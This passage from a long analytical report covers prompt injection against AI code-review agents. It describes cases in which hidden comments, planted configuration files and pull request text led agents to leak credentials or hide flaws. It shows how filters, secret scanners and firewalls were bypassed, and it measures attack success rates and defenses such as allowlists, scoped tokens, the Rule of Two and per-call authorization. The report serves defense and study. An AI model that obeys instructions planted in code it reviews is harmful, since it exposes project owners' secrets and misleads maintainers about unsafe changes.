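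GitHub stopped outsiders from starting such jobs within two days and closed the gap between assignment and reading in July. Khan's attack was a demonstration with no known victim, and GitHub paid him a bounty for it. A second problem he reported was still present in December 2025. GitHub did not consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability. Khan agrees, and calls it a weakness that people must guard against by checking what they give an agent. Checking the issue would not have prevented his own attack, though, because the issue's author could change it afterward.

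Guan's attack on the same agent also began with an issue that a maintainer had to assign. The issue's visible text was harmless, but a hidden HTML comment contained the instructions. Khan had written that, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot does not act on such comments. In Guan's test, the agent read the comment and collected four credentials from the runner.

GitHub's three safeguards against this kind of theft all failed. A filter removed secrets from the commands that the agent ran, but not from other programs on the same machine. A scanner checked the agent's changes for credentials, but did not recognize the form in which the agent had saved them. A firewall limited the agent's connections, but had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so the credentials got out in a file in the agent's pull request.

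GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after he showed from Copilot's own code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent such a leak. GitHub paid him $500 in March 2026. It described the exposure as "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

Similar problems exist on other code hosts. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other code-hosting service, can lead a coding agent to sensitive data. The agent uses the permissions of the developer it works for, which may extend well beyond the project that contains the text.

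### What vendors told their users

Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan for his reports. By the time he published them in April 2026, none had issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalog of software flaws. None answered Lyons's questions about this. Guan told her he knew of users whose projects were pinned to a vulnerable version and who might never learn of the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that security scanners rely on CVEs to warn people.

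The same article gives a reason for the silence that deserves some weight. Prompt injection arises from how a model behaves, no update removes it completely, and the industry has no settled way to disclose it. An advisory to install a new version could make users feel safer than they were. Even so, Anthropic had changed its software in response to Guan, so the older version had a known weakness that the newer one did not. An advisory could have included that fact and the warning that the integration was only for trusted pull requests.

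Practice has changed somewhat since then. Two of the flaws that Meged presented in August 2026 have CVE entries, CVE-2026-12537 and CVE-2026-54316. The first covers Google's agent, and its entry lists the safe versions, which is possible because the flaw was in ordinary software.

Vendors have meanwhile continued to add AI reviewers to pull requests. In December 2026, Smith reported in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that Anthropic had connected its Claude Security product to GitHub's automatic jobs, where it looks for vulnerabilities in proposed changes and recommends fixes. Guan had used a pull request title to subvert much the same task a year earlier.

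### Valid permissions

The attackers in these cases rarely had to forge a credential or get past an access check, because the credential each service checked already allowed the action. Anthropic's security reviewer had permission to comment on the pull request, Google's triage agent to edit the issue, Copilot to add a file to a branch, and Cline's triage job to write to the cache. npm accepted the unauthorized release because the token was genuine.

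The safeguards that failed were mostly of other kinds, such as sandboxes, filters and scanners. Some of those failures can be fixed in ordinary ways. Anthropic could block the file-reading tool from reaching the provider's key without making the agent less useful, because the tool was never meant to have that access. It could not block the agent from posting review comments, because a reviewer has to post them.

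## How well models resist instructions found in code

When the credentials are valid and the tools allow the action, an injected instruction fails only if the model does not follow it. Newer models ignore many injections that older ones followed. But measured attack success rates still range from 0.1% to more than 90%, depending on where the injected text appears, which model reads it and how much effort the attacker makes.

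### Prompt-level defenses

The simplest defense is to tell the model, in the operator's prompt, to treat the text under review as data and not follow instructions in it. Google strengthened these warnings after Guan's attack on its integration. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the time of GPT-3.5, when attackers quickly learned to cancel such warnings with instructions of their own.

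Another defense, spotlighting, uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to the trusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so an AI reviewer would read the request again after the diff.

Developers can also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions first, the user's next and text returned by a tool last. A model that has learned this ranking should treat a command in a diff as part of the code it is reviewing. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes training models to keep instructions separate from data and training them to recognize attacks.

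These defenses make the model less likely to output a harmful tool call. If it outputs one anyway, the harness still carries out the call with the same token and permissions. Delimiters are just more text for the model to interpret. Training creates a tendency based on the developers' examples, and an attacker can look for wording those examples did not cover. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained on generated attacks remained vulnerable when the examples covered too few strategies.

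Tests with fixed attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses, spotlighting and sandwiching, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. The benchmark's own attacks had success rates as low as 1%. An adaptive attack, which revises its text based on the model's responses, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

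The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which compared several defenses on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The defenses that did best against fixed attacks, including one that relies on training, still let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

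*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that did not fail was a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These tests did not involve code review, where a filter may not recognize everything it has to stop. GitHub's secret scanner, also ordinary code, missed the provider's key in Microsoft's test.

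### GitInject's tests in live jobs

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test review agents in real jobs. For each run, it creates a new public repository, installs a workflow file and any secrets the job needs, and opens a pull request or an issue that contains the attacker's text. GitHub runs the job as it would for any other project. When the job ends, GitInject records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call, so they put no outside project at risk.

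The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In these scenarios, the attacker tried to steal credentials, hide a flaw from the reviewer, discover private repositories or run up the owner's bill. If a successful attack would leave a trace in the repository, ordinary code checked for that trace, so the injected text could not influence the check. For attacks on the reviewer's judgment, a Gemini model decided whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

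Not every scenario suited every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 combinations. They ran each combination five times with each model they tested on it, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same outcome. The attack succeeded with at least one model in 15 of the 23 combinations, and every provider's agent was open to at least one serious attack.

The attacks' success depended heavily on where the researchers put the text. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding attacks on the owner's bill.

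| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

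OpenAI's models faced fewer attacks in the first column because the Codex workflow does not handle issues. Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a pull request description or an issue, but seven followed the instructions in both planted configuration files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both channels.

The researchers also compared the channels by giving the same model the same instruction through each. The seven models that followed configuration files provide fourteen such comparisons. In ten, the instruction worked when it was in the file but not when it was in the description. For example, all three Gemini models ignored a request for Google's key in the description but carried it out when it came from the file.

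An instruction hierarchy offers little protection against a file that the harness presents as the owners' guidance, and may make matters worse, because a model that has learned to rank the owners above a stranger has a reason to follow the file. A model can still reject a suspicious instruction that appears to come from the owners, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did. Isbarov and colleagues could not determine whether greater capability, different training or a different system prompt explains this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model they tested, followed both files, so they warn owners not to assume that the next release will solve the problem.

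An attack meant to run up the owner's bill can succeed even if the model refuses. With a very long description, a single review cost $1.11 when the model followed the instruction to write a long answer, and $0.32 when it refused, because the owner still paid for the model to read the description.

### Other code hosts and the limits of five runs

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with Anthropic's agent on GitLab, another code host, and on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. One attack was meant to steal a token and the other to make the reviewer overlook a flaw. Both worked in all five runs on all three sites when the instructions were in a configuration file. Both failed in every run on GitHub and GitLab when the instructions were in the description, but on Hugging Face the agent revealed the token in all five runs and overlooked the flaw in one.

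The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description the same rank as the configuration file, but they did not examine the agent to confirm this. They also wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't show how GitLab's own AI product would behave.

Five runs are too few to show that an attack rarely works. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval the researchers use is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five runs this is 43.4%, so a result of 0 of 5 is compatible with an attack that works two times in five. A result of 5 of 5 is compatible with a success rate as low as 56.6%. By the same formula, bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success.

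To check whether the outcomes depended on exact wording, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of the two attacks for each channel, and ran each paraphrase once with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase in a configuration file worked, and every one in a description failed. This makes it less likely that the difference between the channels was due to wording. But the paraphrases only reworded fixed attacks, and a determined attacker would learn from each failure.

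### What simulations missed

Most other tests of prompt injection simulate the agent's tools, so a command returns a prepared answer instead of running on a real machine. Isbarov and colleagues ran the same attacks in three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the benchmarks' predictions with live results. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 had succeeded in live jobs and 55 had failed.

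AgentDojo correctly predicted only four of the 14 live attacks that succeeded and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14 successes. Their predictions still matched the live outcome more often than AgentDojo's (79.7% versus 73.9%) because most of the live attacks failed.

The missed attacks depended on details of the real runner that the simulations left out. For example, the simulated machine lacked the token that GitHub's checkout step can leave behind, so a model could follow the injected instruction and find nothing. The false alarms occurred because the simulations also lacked the sandbox and network restrictions that stopped some attacks in practice. The researchers note that nobody designed these benchmarks to model code hosts, and that adding the runner's details would bring the simulated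 results closer to the real ones. A simulated rate can still show how often a model follows an injected instruction, but it may not show whether the attack would work in a particular project.

### Cheaper models and flagships

A reviewer may run on every pull request, so owners have a reason to choose a cheap model. Mellafe Zuvic cites a test of 27 models in which an injection presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models did so in 19%.

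These figures count attempts, because the test environment blocked any real harm. The tests did not cover code review, and the source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted the action in every trial, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both configuration files in GitInject, so resisting one kind of injection does not guarantee resisting another.

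Mistral Large and GLM-4.7 were also more likely to attempt the same action when the request was tied to the user's task than when it was crude. The rate rose from 3% to 46% of trials for Mistral Large and from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7. A model that ignores obvious injections may still follow one that resembles its assigned task, and in a code review, instructions about the code can look like part of that task.

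### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan held a competition in which participants wrote their own injections and revised them after seeing the agent's response. The organizers' paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

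An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and did not mention it in its final answer, so the rates leave out cases in which the agent disclosed the harm. The coding scenarios included pull request reviews, with the attacker's text in places such as comments, descriptions and configuration files. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other software tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the examples developers use in safety training.

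Persistent attackers could succeed even against models with a low attack success rate per attempt. Participants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Successful attacks were also reusable. The 44 attacks in the organizers' collection that had defeated Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

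The participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker might not. But they could influence only one turn, so the competition did not test attacks that build up gradually.

### System cards and adaptive attackers

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's capabilities and safety. These results are hard to compare. According to a VentureBeat survey of documents available in mid-2026, Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

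Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases. In coding scenarios, the 15-attempt rate was 0.3%. Across all settings, the 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 and 9.2% for the most resistant model from another developer.

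These figures depend on the version of the benchmark. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the model's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, less than half the figure in the September card. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test.

The September card also describes a stronger test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then built a more powerful attacker, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). Anthropic's probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

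| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

In February, VentureBeat reported a 0% success rate for 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. The September results suggest that such a rate may depend as much on the attacker as on the model. Probes helped considerably, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with Fable 5.1 and in all 40 with Opus 5. Without probes, Sonnet 5 resisted far better than the more capable Opus 5, so the advantage of flagships in the 27-model test does not hold generally.

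Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the evaluation. The Fable 5.1 figure also combines results from two models. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocked about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1, and the older Opus 4.8 answered those instead. All the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

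This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, although the filter may have diverted the more dangerous requests. The combined figure is still the relevant one for a project's owners, because their reviewer may also switch to the older model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 have the same fallback, but some attacks succeeded against those models directly.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that results depended on the attacker. They used groups of cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 simulated scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios, but the full budget of up to 320 attempts in only 66%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, withstood the full budget in 1%. The attacking agents in these tests ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on any of three weaker Gemini models instead, Gemini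 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario.

The researchers had turned off Google's defenses outside the model, and they injected requests for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. They wanted to test whether a model obeys the wrong source, and a model might refuse a harmful request simply because it recognizes the harm. The results may therefore overstate how often the models would carry out an obvious theft. They are more relevant to requests that look innocent, such as an instruction to ignore one type of flaw.

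### Whether better models will solve the problem

Some people at the companies think the problem is nearly under control. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported that it had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test.

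The strongest evidence for this view is that defense has improved along with attack. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 attempts by attackers using the same model in only 17% of scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 87%, even though the attackers using it were much stronger. The models in between scored 82% and 73%, so progress was uneven, but a capable model can sometimes resist an equally capable attacker.

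Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first obstacle is weaker on a public code host, where the workflow file is often public and may show which agent a project uses and which tools that agent has. An attacker can also practice on a copy of the project, where the maintainers are unlikely to see the failures. Microsoft believes one attacker has already done this.

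An attacker who can try many times may succeed even if each attempt rarely works. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An average over many attempts therefore understates the risk from someone who has already found text that works.

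The measured rates also cannot cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. David C argues that a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, which is a reason to expect more such attacks. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Kurakin and colleagues recommend against relying on the model alone, even though their employer developed the most resistant model in their tests.

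Better models still help because they make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. The failure rate a project can accept depends on what its agent could do after a successful attack. If the agent can only post comments, a maintainer may catch a misleading one before it does harm. If it can reach credentials for publishing software, one successful attack may be enough to affect the project's users.

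## Allowlists, scoped tokens and checks on each call

Software outside the model can limit the damage when a model follows an injected instruction. For example, a program that checks the requested tool against an allowlist is not affected by how the instruction is worded. Projects can already apply several such controls at different points in a review job.

An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted items that software checks when the agent or a user requests an action. A list of tools can let a reviewer read files and post comments without letting it run commands. If the reviewer needs commands, another list can name the permitted ones. A list of web addresses can limit which sites it contacts. The workflow can also check the pull request author's standing in the project before starting the agent, and start it only for trusted people, such as members and owners.

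Other controls limit the credentials. Microsoft advises owners to give each token only the permissions its workflow needs, use a separate key for every workflow and environment, and watch for sudden rises in a key's use or requests from new addresses. A one-line setting in the workflow file stops GitHub's checkout step from saving the repository token on the runner's disk. Owners can also let the agent comment on a change but not merge it.

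### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to choose among these controls. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them.

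Stealing a secret through an injection requires all three properties: the attacker's text must reach the agent, and the agent must be able to read the secret and send it somewhere. Removing any one stops the theft, even if the model follows every injected instruction. Meta's rule builds on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. It also counts changes to a system, so it covers an agent that could damage a project without sending anything out.

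An agent that reviews strangers' code has to read untrusted text and publish a review, so sensitive access is the property to remove. Microsoft recommends the rule for AI jobs on GitHub and counts any secret the agent's tools can reach as sensitive access. On a public project, a reviewer that follows the rule could therefore read the public code, but no tokens, provider keys or private repositories. The agent still needs the provider's service to work, so another program has to hold the key for it.

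Meta's own example of a coding agent gives up a different property, exposure to untrusted input. The agent works inside a company and can change some production systems, so Meta filters its input by author to admit only trusted text. This suits a company whose employees write the code, but an open project would lose automatic reviews of outside contributions.

The agent in the GitLost attack had all three properties. It read an outsider's issue, had access to private repositories and posted its answer as a comment, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). Without that access, it would have had nothing private to publish.

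Meta says the rule protects against only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It lists misinformation in the agent's response among the lesser consequences that the rule does not address. This is a large gap for code review, because an agent with no access to secrets satisfies the rule and can still tell a maintainer that a dangerous change is safe. Meta also warns that human approval fails when people confirm a warning without reading it.

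### What GitInject's countermeasures stopped

Isbarov and colleagues measured how many of their attacks several of these controls stopped, and how much useful work each control prevented. They left out the two attacks that arrive through issues, because the controls they tested apply to pull request jobs. Of the nine remaining attacks, three used a configuration file to steal a credential and three used one to make the reviewer overlook a flaw. Two had the same kinds of goals but used the pull request's description, and the last ran up the owner's bill.

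To measure the drawbacks, the researchers also gave the agents five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. They ran every task five times under each configuration.

| Control | Tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Which attacks still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Token kept off the runner's disk | 5 | 6 | Four on the reviewer's judgment, theft of Google's model key, the bill |
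| Fewer tools | 4 | 5 | Four on the reviewer's judgment, the bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Both in the description, the bill |
| Author filter | 4 | 0 | None |
| Advisory agent | 4 | 9 | All, though the agent could not merge changes |
| Cheap combination: token off disk, fewer tools, no Markdown | 4 | 2 | One on the reviewer's judgment, the bill |
| Cheap combination with author filter | 3 | 0 | None |

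Keeping the token off the disk stopped three attacks and had no drawbacks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's checkout step, with or without an AI agent. This measure did not protect Google's model key, because the agent's own program holds that key in memory and the checkout step never handles it.

Removing the agent's ability to run commands also stopped the theft of Google's key, so all four credential attacks in the test failed. It also kept the agent from completing one legitimate task that needed commands. The researchers caution that an attacker might find other routes to the same credentials. The agent still loads a stranger's configuration file as the owners' guidance, so the file can influence how the agent uses its remaining tools.

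Neither control affected the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment. These attacks succeed when the review fails to mention a flaw, so they involve no command or credential that a control could block.

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped three of those four, as well as the credential attacks that used planted configuration files, because those files were Markdown documents. But it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer. Isbarov and colleagues say the general remedy is to exclude every agent configuration file that comes from an untrusted branch, but a list of those files made today may miss ones that the agent's next release introduces.

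The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, whose pull requests no longer started the agent. The researchers point out that this result reflects their choice of attacks. A malicious configuration file that the owners had already merged would still load. An open project would also lose more than the score of four tasks out of five suggests, because every contributor outside the trusted list would lose automatic review.

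Making the agent advisory stopped none of the nine attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by one. This result understates the control's value, because the researchers counted an attack on the reviewer's judgment as successful if the review omitted the flaw, whether or not anyone merged the change. With an advisory agent, a person still decides whether to merge. But the agent can still leak a credential in its comment, and a maintainer who trusts the misleading review may merge the change.

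Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining tool restrictions with Markdown removal as a baseline for projects that want fully automatic reviews of outside contributions. With both controls in place, two of the nine attacks still succeeded, and the reviewer completed four of the five tasks. With either control alone, it also failed one task, presumably the same one.

One of the two surviving attacks used the pull request description to persuade the reviewer not to report a flaw, and the other used a very long description to increase the cost of running the model. Owners cannot lower GitHub's limit on description length, but they could limit the cost by checking the input's size before calling the model. This check would also reject some large but legitimate pull requests.

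These counts cover a small set of fixed attacks, so two out of nine is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. An adaptive attacker might do better against some controls than others. Rewording an instruction might help against a reviewer's judgment, which depends on the model, but it does not help steal a token that is not on the disk.

### Permitted items with a second use

Isbarov and colleagues removed tools that their attacks needed. An allowlist gives less protection when the agent needs a tool or address that an attacker can also use. Google's triage agent, for example, was allowed only four commands, but it leaked its keys through the command for editing issues.

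Anthropic included the model-sharing site Hugging Face in a list of approved web addresses for Claude Code's web-fetching tool. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-54316, explains that this created a flaw because the approval covered the whole site, including repositories an attacker controlled. The agent could fetch files from them without asking the user, and an operator's own tool restrictions did not apply to those requests.

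Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so the requests could carry information to the attacker. Anyone who could place text in the agent's context could have used this channel to extract files, environment secrets or command output. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. The record rates its severity as medium (6.0 out of 10), and a June 23, 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic issued several patches during disclosure before assigning the CVE.

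The allowlist failed for two reasons. First, every request for a page also gives the site some information, so a tool for fetching data can also send data out. Second, approving a site by name approves everything on it, no matter who put it there. Anthropic could have approved particular pages instead, but somebody would then have had to keep that longer list up to date, much as with Hardy's rule for opening files.

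Claude Code had a similar flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-55284, because its list of safe commands was too broad (GitLab, 2025). An attacker who could place text in the agent's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw and forced users of versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

### Names and the things they refer to

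In these cases the agent used exactly the site or command on the list. A list can also fail because the software checks a name that refers to something other than what it expects. Claude Code was supposed to read files only inside its working directory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) explains that the software checked whether the requested path began with the directory's name instead of working out where the file actually was. A different directory whose name began with the same characters therefore passed the check. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed such a directory and a way to get text to the agent.

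Workflow files have the same weakness when they use actions, which are ready-made steps from other projects. A workflow usually identifies an action by a tag or branch, which the action's maintainers can later move to different code. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made lockfiles generally available to address this. A lockfile records the exact version of each action, and the job runs that version even if the tag or branch moves. GitHub's Agentic Workflows recognize forks in a similar way. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the check compares repository ID numbers, which stay the same when an owner renames a repository.

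Both measures ensure that a name leads to the intended thing, but they do not control what the agent does with it. Checking the site's identity exactly would not have prevented the Hugging Face leak, because the agent contacted the real Hugging Face.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

An allowlist determines which tools an agent has, but not what it may do with each one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential might let an agent into a system, but does not by itself establish which actions are authorized.

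Mellafe Zuvic calls the list of tools "capability gating" and contrasts it with per-call authorization, which decides whether a specific call, with its values, is allowed. (By "capability" he means a tool the agent has, not the unforgeable references that Hardy came to prefer.) Suppose a support agent has a tool for issuing refunds, and injected text makes the model request one to an attacker's account. The tool is on the list, the amount is a number and the account number has the right format. The refund goes through unless something also checks whether this account may receive money.

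The same distinction applies to a reviewer with a tool for posting comments. The list of tools allows it to comment. A check on each call could also compare the pull request named in the call with the one in GitHub's record of the event, which the model does not write. The reviewer could then comment only on the change under review.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex, all common software for building agents. He also read the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for ordinary code that checks the values in a call against a policy after the model requests the call and before the tool runs, and blocks the call if the check fails. None of them did this by default.

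LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but they have to set it up themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not record a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports keys with limited permissions. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, customer and other details that the model supplies.

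The audit covers particular versions of public code, and Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service. Stripe's servers may make further checks that the public code does not show. He does not describe his findings as vulnerabilities, because all three projects leave authorization to the developers who build on them. The risk arises when a developer assumes the list of tools already handles authorization.

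### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools and checks every call in ordinary code. A call has to pass these checks in order:

1. **Scope:** the owner's policy has to include the requested tool.
2. **Authorization:** values that the policy restricts, such as an account number, have to be on the list of permitted values.
3. **Money:** a payment has to be a real number between zero and a fixed limit.
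4. **Repetition:** if the policy requires it, a call that changes something has to come with a key, supplied from outside the model, that prevents the same action from running twice.
5. **Default:** ScopeGate blocks anything that has not passed every check, including calls that cause an error.

The policy has to come from people or data that the model cannot influence. If the model could add accounts to the permitted list, an injected instruction could make it add one and then use it. Mellafe Zuvic extends this requirement to policies that a model helped to write beforehand, which makes it hard to meet for a project that already uses AI to write its configuration.

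In the main demonstration, he gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's standard process made the change in a simulated payment system. With ScopeGate in place, the authorization check blocked the same request because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list.

He then tried 48 prepared ways around the checks, including altered spellings, misleading data types and unusual amounts. ScopeGate blocked them all, but only after he fixed an error that the tests revealed. An earlier version had accepted NaN ("not a number") as a payment amount, because NaN is never greater than the payment limit. In another test, an attacking model made 40 attempts and received the reason each time ScopeGate blocked one. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorized requests. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless requests,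 which it allowed.

Three models, including the Latin American model Latam-GPT, each requested an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every request. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests.

A single author wrote both the control and its tests, and 40 attempts are few for an adaptive attacker. Repeating the same attempts would add little, because ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request. Errors are more likely to remain in how the code handles inputs that nobody has tried, as happened with the payment limit. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the zeros apply only to the attacks he tested, and he recommends longer attacks and tests by other people.

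ScopeGate suits payments well because a merchant can list its own accounts and set a maximum amount. A project can similarly limit a reviewer to one pull request and a set number of comments. But nobody can list all the acceptable comments in advance, so the model still generates the text of the review, which is the most important value in the call.

### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines many of these controls in one system. GitHub (2026) released it in public preview in June. It became generally available for every repository on GitHub's main site on October 28, 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). The repository owner describes a task in ordinary language and chooses some settings. GitHub's software turns these into a standard workflow file that specifies each job's permissions.

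GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, and will misuse the channels it has. The system therefore runs the agent in one job and changes the repository in another. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the steps.

Before the agent starts, the system checks the role of the person who triggered the workflow. It also neutralizes HTML tags in the issue or pull request, removes links to sites not on an allowlist and truncates very long text. This protects against some formatting tricks, but a plainly worded instruction can pass through unchanged.

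The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, with permission only to read from GitHub. A firewall limits its connections to listed domains. The model provider's key and the credentials for other tools stay in separate containers. A proxy forwards the agent's requests to the model, so the agent never handles the key. GitHub warns that the proxy does not distinguish between programs inside the agent's container. An injected instruction might therefore still lead the agent to use the key and spend the owner's money, even though the agent could not reveal the key.

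When the agent proposes a comment or pull request, the system saves the proposal as a file. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the owner has permitted this type of action and whether the agent has made too many proposals, for example more than three pull requests. The code also removes secrets and unwanted links. In a separate job, a second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the proposals, and by default nothing goes ahead unless that agent approves.

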